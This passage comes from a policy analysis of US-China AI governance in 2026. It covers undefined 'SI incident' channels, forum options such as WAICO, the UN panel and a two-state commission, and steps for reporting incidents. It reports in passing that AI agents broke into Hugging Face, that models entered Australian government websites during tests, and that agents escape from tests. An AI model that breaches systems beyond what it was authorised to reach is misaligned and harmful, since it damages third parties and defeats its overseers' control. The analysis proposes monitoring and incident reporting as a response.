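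OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* followed on 21 September, the day after Bessent suggested an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. This version is clearer about its subject. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), it applies to frontier models and companies, and national governments would decide whether to adopt the standards. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the standards could cover how capabilities are measured, human oversight of automated AI research, and incident reporting with common severity levels. They would apply to both open and closed models, but OpenAI does not intend them as licences or compulsory approval. The company would build on safety institutes in ten countries. These do not include China, although its membership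 had been the most striking part of the May proposal.

### The checklist applied

Two other proposals differ widely in scope. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. That November, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

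| Proposal | Main job | Test for the systems covered | Activities covered | Expressly left out | Would July's break-in count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Agree and enforce limits | Capability or compute, with no figure | Development and deployment | Models below the threshold, and what an AI may say | Not stated |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2025 | Cooperate on development and governance | None | None specified | Nothing | Not stated |
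| MIRI draft, 2025 | Agree limits | Training compute, with a ban above 10^24 FLOP | Training, and research towards superintelligence | Current applications considered safe | Only if the model broke a limit |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Set standards | None | None specified | Nothing | Not stated |
| OpenAI, 21 September 2026 | Set standards | Frontier models, with no figure | Testing, automated research and incident reporting | Licensing and compulsory approval | Probably |
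| US-China dialogue and channel, September 2026 | Exchange views and warn | None | None specified | Nothing in the texts, but chip controls in practice | Probably, on Bessent's examples |

Only the MIRI draft contains a number that a developer could check before training. A body's name does not settle its scope either. The Asia Society, an American non-profit, has proposed a "Board of Technology", a name that could cover biotechnology and telecommunications as easily as AI.

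Officials can exchange views on risks without a threshold for which topics count, since discussing a marginal topic has no consequences. But an incident channel needs a threshold, because an official on night duty has to decide whether a particular event requires a call to the other capital.

### Two names and no definitions

Washington and Beijing use different names for the subject of their dialogue. The White House nevertheless announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump objects to the usual term because he says "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", The Korea Times reports. He wrote after the talks that Xi "seemed to like" the new name.

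China has neither confirmed nor denied this, according to Mint. Its foreign ministry respected the American wording, but said that the technologies were continuously developing and that all parties could seek consensus "in light of the latest situation". That leaves Beijing free to adopt the American term later or not at all.

The difference between the English "SI" and the Chinese "AI" is harmless if both terms mean the same thing, but neither government has put that in writing. The White House text promises a channel for "SI incidents". In 2023, OpenAI used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than AGI, and under that definition the channel would not cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Under Trump's meaning, it would cover those agents and also a faulty customer-service chatbot. A sentence stating that the two terms are equivalent would prevent a dispute over the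 name, but the drafters would still have to decide which AI incidents the channel should cover.

The leaders were no more exact about safeguards in Shenzhen. On 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have safeguards, at least on a minimal basis. When NBC asked what a minimal basis meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, as HuffPost Greece reported from Reuters. The Czech news site iDNES.cz reports the same exchange, along with a looser account from Russian President Vladimir Putin, who met both men in Shenzhen. Putin said the three leaders broadly agreed that they should pay attention to some areas of AI use to prevent security threats.

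Leaders often agree in principle and leave the terms to officials. But neither government has said which officials will define the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced.

### No agreed object called AI

Proposals may leave their scope open because governments use "AI" to refer to different concerns. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes about six weeks in which frontier developers joined the G7 leaders in France, all 193 UN members opened a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and China prepared to host its own World AI Conference. A minister worried about access to AI and a laboratory worried about runaway agents could attend the same meeting and talk mostly about different subjects.

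The American government has also cited uncertainty about AI as an argument against global rules. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September that nobody could effectively regulate a technology that people did not yet fully understand, according to 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026).

However, a drafter does not have to define AI as a whole. The EU and California identified a group of frontier models without settling what counts as AI in every other case. The Trump administration has been specific too. SiliconANGLE reports that a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to briefly withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June.

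At the same Security Council meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoided the problem by describing uses and events. He asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The breadth of the word "AI" may explain the general wording of the September texts, but it did not prevent the two governments from adding a few examples.

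### Bodies copied by analogy

Altman cited global aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as models for his forum. Aviation rules apply to aircraft and the people who operate them, financial standards mainly to banks, and IAEA safeguards to nuclear material. In each case the scope follows from the body's function, so drafters cannot copy a scope until they have decided what their own body will do.

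The choice of model affects what an AI body would oversee and when. Amodei prefers rules closer to those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies an aircraft design before airlines may fly it. An AI body on that model would focus on product releases, while one based on the IAEA would focus on an input, such as chips, and would start much earlier.

According to SiliconANGLE, Altman argues that rival powers have found ways to govern dangerous technologies together, since the IAEA worked while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals. But the agency checked other countries, not those arsenals, so its record provides little evidence about how to manage the two rivals.

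A proposal can still be specific when it borrows a model. OpenAI used the IAEA comparison in 2023 and included a type of threshold, a set of powers and a list of exclusions. Lehane's version used the same comparison but included none of these. The analogy may have made the omissions easier to overlook, because readers already have an idea of what the IAEA does.

### Ambiguity that lets both sides sign

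Diplomats sometimes choose words that each side can read in its own way. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledges" but does not endorse the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, and the two governments have relied on that wording ever since. The two names for the AI dialogue similarly let Trump tell Americans that Xi accepted his term, while Chinese officials continue to use their own.

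The timing in September also supports this explanation. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the plan on Sunday 20 September and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. The White House announced an agreement by the following Friday. Officials can agree on a sentence in five days, but a list of reportable incidents would take longer.

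Stanciuc describes the American proposal as applying to AI incidents serious enough to qualify as national security events. The published text refers only to "SI incidents". If her description is accurate, the only indication of the required severity was removed within that week.

The same summit produced much more specific promises on trade than on AI. The two governments agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. Trade officials had been preparing those items for months. The AI provisions may have been unfinished rather than deliberately ambiguous. If so, more working meetings would help complete them.

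Whatever its cause, ambiguity is a problem for a warning system. Two governments can use different names for years without harm. But if only one thinks a stolen model requires a call, they will discover the disagreement after a theft, when the other's failure to call looks like concealment.

### Secrecy about military use

Bessent's account of Shenzhen is vague about which military decisions require human involvement. On CNBC on 20 November, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to Rediff. He added that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first phrase would include a drone's decision to change course under fire, while the second might include only a large attack. Bessent did not explain what "major" meant. Xinhua reported only that AI should remain under human control.

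Precise terms would reveal military information. If the Pentagon listed the actions it considered major, Chinese planners would learn which actions American machines might take alone. Each military also has an interest in letting the other overestimate its restraint. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) notes that the two countries reached this understanding while competing for supremacy in AI.

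But secrecy does not rule out a narrow definition. The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons and disclosed nothing about either country's plans. Military secrecy also cannot explain the gaps in civilian proposals, such as OpenAI's May proposal, which left the models out.

### Fear that precise terms will date

The Chinese foreign ministry's remark about continuously developing technologies points to a reasonable worry, because compute thresholds quickly become outdated and the EU has been slow to revise its own. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wants American rules that are based on capability and evolve with the technology.

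This is a good reason to put numbers in an annex but not to leave out the scope, because a definition of an event can last much longer than a threshold. Lehane's September article includes such a definition. It supports requiring companies to notify the victim promptly when a model, during development or evaluation, gets past another organisation's security controls without authorisation and materially accesses, alters or destroys that organisation's protected systems or confidential information.

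That definition doesn't refer to chips, thresholds or training methods, so it would still make sense if developers trained models in a completely different way. It would also have covered the July break-in. The two governments could adapt it for their channel by adding that the victim is in the other country and that the developer's government must pass on the warning. The company that in May proposed an international body without a scope had published a usable definition of an incident by September, though for domestic law.

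Lehane also sets clear limits on the domestic rules, which he wants to cover a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not become a general policy on open-weight models. He is less exact about international standards for when development should "slow or stop". He supports them but names no event or capability that would trigger a halt. A halt would be a much greater burden on OpenAI than notifying a victim.

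### Reluctance to say what each side would give up

Precise terms let critics at home see what a government has conceded. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. After the talks, he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, and that it would keep its lead, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but in both Trump was assuring Americans that he had given nothing away.

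Chip export controls are the clearest example of a subject the United States would not discuss. Stanciuc reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the September talks excluded controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. She describes these controls as what Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Greer stated the exclusion in one sentence, so the administration could be exact about what it would not discuss, even though it left "SI incidents" undefined.

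Neither published text contains the exclusion. It kept chip controls out of the talks but did not oblige Washington to leave them unchanged. The rule announced on 16 November requires licences to ship advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, but Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks there.

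CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new curbs as one threat to the improvement in relations. There is still a case for leaving chips out of the AI talks. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or export controls, and that starting with something easy could build trust.

The Trump administration may not yet know what it would give up. KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling American chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish, and that Trump has acknowledged both views. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The disagreement within the administration makes any American promise of chips in return for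 restraint even harder to believe.

Reluctance explains the missing limits better than it explains the undefined incident channel, because both governments would give up much less by sharing warnings than by accepting limits. The channel is more likely undefined because the work on it is unfinished.

### The defence of starting loose

A framework agreement sets out general duties and leaves specific limits to later agreements, usually called protocols. Supporters of starting with a framework agreement on AI can point to the treaties on the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to cooperate on research, monitoring and the exchange of information, but did not require them to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were damaging the layer.

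Governments had tried to agree on cuts and failed. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict CFCs in aerosols, while the European Community preferred a cap on production. They still signed the general convention and kept negotiating. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs and then halve it by 1999. In 1990, the members agreed to phase these chemicals out.

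On this reading, the September texts could be the AI equivalent of the Vienna Convention, and detailed rules might follow within a few years. But the September texts leave open both what they cover and what duties they impose, while the Vienna Convention was loose only about duties. The convention defined the ozone layer, and an annex listed the substances that might affect it, so members knew what they were protecting and roughly which chemicals a protocol would cover.

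The ozone negotiators also had a target date. The Vienna conference adopted a resolution calling for further talks aimed at a protocol in 1987. The US-China texts set a date only for the next exchange of views, and Trump's joint guardrails have no date.

Scientific evidence also helped. In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which other researchers could check with their own instruments. The July break-in at Hugging Face was a comparable shock, but it has not led to a similar agreement. At the Security Council two months later, Kratsios wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing good practice, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms.

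The structure of the industry is more encouraging. A few companies made most CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. Frontier AI also depends on a few companies, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for common standards. However, DuPont could expect to sell substitutes for CFCs, while a developer that gives up a more capable model has no obvious substitute to sell. Some also expect a lead in AI to change the military balance between great powers, which no one expected of a lead in refrigerants.

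The greatest difference may be time. About two and a half years separated the convention from the protocol, and a tonne of CFCs did as much damage at the end of that period as at the beginning. In the same time, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall to about a thirteenth if efficiency improved 2.8-fold a year, and to less than an eightieth if it improved sixfold a year. A compute threshold set at the start of talks would therefore be badly out of date by the time an agreement was signed.

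The climate treaties show that a framework can also leave the countries that matter most without binding targets. Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992 and added the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The United States never ratified the protocol, and the protocol set no binding target for China. The two countries could avoid the same outcome on AI by adding to their dialogue a description of the systems and events that concern them and a date for the first detailed rules. Neither addition would limit what their companies may build.

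### What precision costs

The MIRI draft is the most exact proposal in the table and would require the most of its members. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold above which California imposes only reporting and safety duties. American and Chinese developers would have to stop training frontier models, and both governments would have to accept checks on where AI chips are and how they are being used.

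A president can support "minimal" safeguards without upsetting anyone, but accepting a limit of 10^24 would mean telling OpenAI and Google to abandon their next models. A proposal with a number is therefore easier to reject, and an early rejection could make it harder to discuss other limits. But a looser agreement may not restrain anyone, because nobody can enforce a rule without knowing whom it covers. According to SiliconANGLE, analysts writing for Brookings argued in the summer that the G7 should accept the industry's offer to help set standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

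Precise rules are hard to accept mainly when they take away something valuable. The 1988 missile-launch agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union specified exactly what to notify and when, but it did not reduce either country's arsenal. Vague promises can also cause problems. If the United States agreed that AI must remain "under human control" and China read this as covering automatic missile defences, China would accuse the United States of violating a limit it never meant to accept.

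Drafters could therefore specify now which break-ins and thefts require a warning, and leave the number for a training limit blank until an agreed date.

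## Choosing the members and the forum

How many states must sign an agreement depends on its purpose. The United States and China can decide by themselves which break-ins require a warning, but to keep advanced chips from third parties they need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies make the chips or the machines that produce them. The forum could be a commission of the two states, a small group of AI powers, a body open to every state, or several bodies that divide the work.

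### What Washington and Beijing will accept

Trump told the other APEC leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," as The Daily Jagran (2026), an Indian newspaper, reported. He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said its bad elements needed careful management. The next day he announced joint guardrails with Xi. The two statements are consistent if Trump objects to rules from a global body but not to a bargain he makes himself, although he has not drawn that distinction in public.

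Xi's public position is close to the opposite. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, he said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and asked for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for an early governance framework with broad consensus and a central role for the United Nations, the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (2026) reported. His ministry's spokesman added that China wants respect for every country's "digital sovereignty" and a stronger voice for developing countries.

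China's emphasis on sovereignty could later give Beijing a reason to refuse foreign inspectors, but it has not kept China out of bilateral arrangements. In Shenzhen, Xi asked Trump for coordination between their countries on AI security, though EconoTimes notes that the Chinese account of the meeting describes no specific mechanism. China would probably accept a UN body and the United States would not, so a two-state commission is the only form that both governments have shown they will join.

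### The four forms side by side

The entries below are typical of each form, and a treaty could change most of them.

| Feature | Two-state commission | Small club of AI powers | Body open to all states | Several bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Both must agree | Consensus | Majority vote or consensus | Each has its own |
| Secretariat | Two national offices | Rotating chair or small staff | Permanent international staff | Several, with nobody over them all |
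| Funding | Each side pays its own costs | Members share modest costs | Dues, often scaled to income | Separate budgets |
| Speed | Hours for a warning, months for a rule | Months or years | Usually years | Depends on the body |
| Secrecy | High | Moderate | Low | Can suit each task |
| Legitimacy with outsiders | Low | Low to moderate | High | Moderate |
| Jobs it suits | Warn, explain, agree limits | Deny third parties | None of the six alone, but useful for testing standards | All six |

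Consensus becomes much harder as membership grows. Suppose each member has an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting a proposal. The chance that all members accept it is 81 per cent with two members, 43 per cent with eight, and only about 2 per cent with 38. Real governments bargain and follow their allies, so the actual decline is less steep. Majority voting would avoid the problem, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let a majority of other states decide which AI models its laboratories may train.

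### The Board of Trade as a working model

The two countries already have a new joint commission, the Board of Trade, but it deals with tariffs. Trump and Xi agreed on it in Beijing in May 2026. Officials worked out its rules at the September consultations in New York and Washington, according to Fakti.bg's *US and China discuss tariffs ahead of Trump–Xi meeting* (2026). The Board first met on 13 November, by video. UA.News' *US and China hold first meeting of Trade Council* reported that officials from the US Trade Representative's office and the Treasury took part in the meeting, which came a week after Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer spoke to He Lifeng.

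The Board announced no new decisions or deadlines that day, but its Agriculture Working Group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November to discuss product regulation, market access and trade, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The governments therefore took six months to get from the leaders' agreement to a first meeting, and only ten more days to convene specialists. An AI commission could use the same arrangement, with one working group for incidents and another for testing.

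The Board also shows that a joint commission can do little alone. Both countries must still complete domestic legal procedures before any of the planned tariff cuts take effect. An AI rule that bound OpenAI or DeepSeek would need similar procedures in each country, and in the United States it might need Congress to act.

A two-state commission has clear advantages for exchanging warnings and explanations. Either government can send a notice without a vote, and officials can discuss a software flaw that neither side would reveal to dozens of other states. The commission also costs little because each side pays its own staff, as the American and Soviet governments did for their commission on missile treaties. But each side can veto any decision, which matters more when they are negotiating limits, because a deadlock leaves both countries free to keep racing.

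### A separate board for technology

In the Asia Society's *Proposing a "Board of Technology" to Manage U.S.-China AI Tech Competition*, Triolo and Qian propose a third board, the Board of Technology Stability, alongside the Board of Trade and a planned Board of Investment. They argue that export controls, AI, biotechnology and critical minerals now affect one another too much for separate agencies to handle. For instance, when the United States restricted chips, China restricted rare earths.

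The Board would have five permanent functions:

- assess how a decision about one technology affects the others
- review export controls as the technology changes
- bring together model evaluation, AI safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity
- coordinate policy on supply chains
- hold a regular dialogue between the two countries

The dialogue would include crisis communication, so the Board could carry warnings and explanations as well as hear disputes. But several other functions look like work for one government. Triolo and Qian want regular reviews of whether American chip controls still protect strategic capabilities and how China might respond. Washington would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials help decide which chips China may not buy. The design would be clearer if each government had its own council to coordinate its policy, and the two councils met in a joint board.

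The Board's broad agenda is also a risk because it would tie AI warnings to the quarrel over chips. The incident channel should therefore stay outside the Board, even though the Board's supporters can argue that a wider agenda makes bargains possible, such as easier chip licences in return for steadier supplies of rare earths. Triolo and Qian hoped the leaders would launch the Board at the September summit, but the two governments announced the narrower AI dialogue there instead.

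### A club of AI powers

A club that admitted only states with leading frontier developers would consist of the United States and China, and would be no different from a commission. With a looser test, the club could also admit Britain and France for their laboratories, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan for their chip industries. This larger club would be suited to denying dangerous capabilities to third parties, because its members could control most of the supply.

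China would sit with the United States and six members that are American allies or depend on American security. It would insist on consensus, which would give the club eight vetoes instead of two. Taiwan's membership poses a further problem because Beijing does not recognise it as a state. APEC avoided this by calling its members "economies" and admitting Taiwan in 1991 as "Chinese Taipei". A chip club could do the same, and would have good reason to include Taiwan because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

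A club can run with almost no staff. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no permanent secretariat, and Japan's mission in Vienna serves as its point of contact. The group decides by consensus, which has allowed China to hold up India's application for years.

Most existing technology clubs leave China out. The United States leads one, Pax Silica, which Trump promotes as a way to secure AI and chip supply chains from China, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. It can coordinate American allies, but it cannot manage the rivalry with China because it is designed to exclude China.

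### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built its own body on the opposite principle. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 and presented it as a way to make AI development and governance more open, inclusive and equitable, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China on 16 July 2026. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed at the same ceremony, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

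Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members on 9 November. That matches the earlier 29 plus these eight if the 29 did not include China. Pakistan's foreign minister has spoken of about 50 members, according to the Syrian state agency SANA (2026), but he may have counted countries that had promised to join. No G7 or EU country was among the July signatories, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes.

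RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main tasks as harmonising technical standards, making AI products work together and supporting open-source software (*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026). The Russian site Klerk.ru (2026) adds joint research, education and help with national AI strategies. Neither list includes inspecting laboratories, limiting models or requiring governments to report accidents.

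The organisation is still taking shape. China was the first country to ratify the agreement, and Russia's government then accepted it by a decree that took effect on 26 November. Klerk.ru gives the same date for the agreement's entry into force, but may have confused the agreement with the decree. Under the decree, Russia's foreign ministry must notify Beijing of the acceptance (Vesti.ru, 2026). Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first summit of members in Beijing, where Iran asked for a department on AI ethics. Pakistan's foreign minister expects the governing board to meet for the first time in mid-December. Public accounts of the agreement do not explain how the board will vote or who will pay for its work.

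In a June 2026 draft, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compare WAICO with the alternatives. They coded fifteen instruments and institutions from their public documents. To measure orientation, they scored each one from 0 to 1 on several principles, added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracted those for rights and safety, so the result can range from −2 to +3. They measured formalisation by counting how many of five features a body has: a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

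| Instrument or institution | Who may join | Orientation | Formalisation (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | Invited states | −1.0 | 2 |
| Network of AI Safety Institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | One region | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no established body combined open membership, no test of values and an agenda that puts development first, as WAICO does. They interpret WAICO as the start of a second pole in AI governance, but rate it the least developed of the fifteen they compared, tied with two declarations. Their draft predates the signing. WAICO now has an agreement and a list of founding members, so it should score at least 2 for formalisation.

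The orientation score is a poor guide to whether a body could manage the US-China rivalry. Because safety counts against development in the score, a body that does a lot of both gets the same score as one that does neither. Founding statements also tend to be more generous than negotiated legal texts, and the study acknowledges that it used a founding statement for WAICO's position and legal texts for several other bodies' positions.

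In November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO. The United States would get one seat among about 40 in an organisation that China proposed and hosts. Even if Trump accepted, WAICO would be a bad place to send a warning about a software flaw, because Iran, Russia and dozens of other governments might learn of the flaw. Its work on technical standards could eventually help with shared testing. For now, WAICO meets poorer countries' demand for access to AI, which the two-power talks do not address.

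### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from any country. Each year they write a report summarising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and researchers to compare practices. It met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding rules or inspect anyone, and both mandates exclude military AI.

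The United States let the resolution pass but later opposed the panel. In February 2026, the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the experts, and the United States cast one of the two votes against, although the nominees included Americans. China supported both bodies. It had also sponsored a 2024 resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which the Assembly adopted by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the WAICO signing.

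The panel can still be useful despite American opposition, because officials in both capitals can read its experts' assessments of, for example, how often agents escape from tests. But the panel relies on published research, and the models that worry governments most may be unreleased.

### Dividing the tasks

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* and several other proposals treat AI governance as a list of functions, and one organisation need not perform them all. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect a "regime complex", meaning overlapping institutions with no single authority above them. Climate policy works this way, with treaties, a scientific panel, development funds and smaller groups such as the G20.

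They see three advantages. Different bodies can make progress at the same time, the members can vary with the issue, and work can begin through voluntary agreements before anyone ratifies a treaty. They also warn of gaps, duplication, and "forum shopping", in which a dissatisfied government turns to a friendlier body or creates a rival one. Their paper appeared before China proposed WAICO, but WAICO and Pax Silica now look like examples of that danger.

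The advantages are greater here because the six jobs need such different members. One possible division is as follows.

| Job | Main forum | Role for others |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Two-state commission | Countries at risk receive the warning too |
| Explain | Two-state commission | A country that suffered harm can submit evidence |
| Set shared testing practice | Two-state working group | British and European testers observe, and the UN panel reviews published methods |
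| Agree limits | Two-state commission | Countries that host the data centres consent to checks |
| Deny third parties | Club that includes the chip suppliers | States that buy AI are consulted before a restriction |
| Settle disputes | Board of Trade or a technology board | Affected allies can state their case |

Two rules would reduce the risk of gaps and forum shopping. The bodies should use one set of definitions, so that an event that counts as theft of model weights in the commission also counts in the chip club. Each body should also have its own founding document, which stays in force if another body fails.

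Under this plan, somebody still has to notice when two bodies contradict each other. The commission's two heads could review the whole arrangement twice a year. They would have no authority over WAICO or the UN, but they could at least keep their own agreements consistent.

### What other countries would lose

A two-power format is quick partly because it excludes other governments. The European Union has binding rules for frontier models but no developer on par with the leading American or Chinese ones. If the two powers settled on their own tests, companies might focus on those and treat the European tests as a formality. Britain hosted the first AI summit and has an experienced government institute for testing models, but it would have no formal say in which tests the two powers adopted.

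The chip-making allies have more at stake in any bargain over hardware. The Netherlands and Japan restricted sales of chip-making machines to China after the United States pressed them to. Washington could trade those restrictions for a Chinese concession, or promise Beijing that the allies would keep them at a certain level. Either way, Dutch and Japanese companies would gain or lose sales under a deal their governments had not negotiated.

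For countries that buy AI, the main risk is that the United States and China jointly decide to restrict access. India is a large market with limited access to the most advanced models, and The Daily Jagran reports that India prefers flexible governance to strict, uniform rules. It might have to accept uniform rules if both suppliers adopted them. A simpler danger is that an escaped AI agent could damage a hospital in Kenya, and the hospital would get no warning through a channel that connects only Washington and Beijing.

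A duty to warn any country whose systems are at risk would fix that last problem with little downside, since the sender could describe only the attack and the remedy and leave out the developer's secrets. The duty should exempt cases where a warning would help the attacker, or governments would be slow to comply.

Observers are harder to arrange. British experts would know a lot about testing, but China would probably regard them as a second American delegation because Britain and the United States share intelligence so closely. The commission could balance them with experts from a WAICO member such as Indonesia. Observers could attend sessions on general methods and leave before officials discussed a particular model.

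If an agreement applies inside another country, that country should have a right to refuse. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent. Some of the American missiles were in Western Europe, so the United States signed a separate agreement with Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain to let Soviet inspectors into the bases there. A US-China limit on AI training would need similar consent from Malaysia if Chinese companies rented chips in Malaysian data centres.

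The commission could also publish a yearly summary and answer questions about it at the UN's Global Dialogue. That would give smaller states information and a chance to object, but no power to change the result, and many of them would consider this too little. They would have more bargaining power on chips and open-weight models, where the United States and China need other countries to apply the rules.

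### Which ministry should lead

Finance and trade officials run the present dialogue largely because Bessent and He Lifeng were already meeting. At Geneva in 2024, White House and State Department officials led the American side, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. No second meeting followed, while the trade officials have at least produced two matching promises. Trump also listens to Bessent, which matters a lot in this administration.

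Neither the Treasury nor China's Ministry of Commerce has much expertise in AI. Triolo and Qian describe an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, in which the technical agencies understand the systems but cannot direct policy. They list at least eight American departments and agencies involved in technology policy, and a similar number in China. He Lifeng, as a vice-premier, ranks above the ministers whose help he needs, but Bessent has no authority over the Commerce Department or the Pentagon.

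| Possible American lead | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Has a working relationship with He Lifeng | Little technical knowledge, and ties AI to trade |
| Commerce | Contains CAISI, which tests models | Also writes the chip controls |
| State | Experience with treaties and allies | Weak control over domestic agencies |
| National Security Council | Can coordinate every department | Small staff that changes with the president |

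Someone outside Commerce should lead, although the department seems the natural choice. If Commerce led, a Chinese official who admitted an accident at DeepSeek would be informing the department that decides which Chinese companies lose access to American chips. CAISI could still supply experts, as the technical agencies must in any arrangement.

The National Security Council is probably the best long-term lead on the American side, with a vice-premier as its Chinese counterpart. The council's staff could bring in the Pentagon when an incident involved a military network, which the Treasury would struggle to do. But the dialogue could lose its most effective American sponsor if Bessent were replaced suddenly. The two governments could start by keeping Bessent and He as chairs and giving each a deputy who works only on AI.

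The deputies would need their own mandate. A short memorandum could identify their offices, set two meetings a year and state that the meetings will continue if the trade consultations stop. Without that clause, the AI dialogue could lapse with the trade truce in January, even if neither government had complaints about the dialogue.

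## Setting up and running an AI incident channel

The incident channel would be the two deputies' most urgent task, because Trump and Xi have promised one but neither government has published a procedure for it. In September, Bessent said officials would next discuss protocols for an "incident line" and try to agree on the leading dangers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

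The procedure could have seven steps. The deadlines here are illustrative.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline | Main choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the event | Company | As it happens, if the agent has internet access | How closely to watch tests |
| Report it | Company, to its own government | 24 hours after discovery | First facts or a full account |
| Grade it | Government's technical desk | Within the limit for sending | Access or damage as the trigger |
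| Decide to notify | Duty officer | Within the limit for sending | Duty or discretion |
| Send the form | One desk to the other | 1 to 48 hours after the company's report | What to withhold |
| Answer questions | Sending government, helped by the company | First reply within 24 hours | Who speaks |
| Close the case | Both desks | 60 days | Joint or separate findings |

### From the company to its government

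OpenAI's models entered Australian government websites in June 2026, but the company found out only in mid-August, while reviewing old tests because of the Hugging Face break-in (IT-Online, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). A domestic rule should therefore require companies to monitor agents live whenever a test gives them internet access, and to store the logs where the agents cannot alter them. Live monitoring costs money and may slow research, so tests on isolated computers could have lighter rules.

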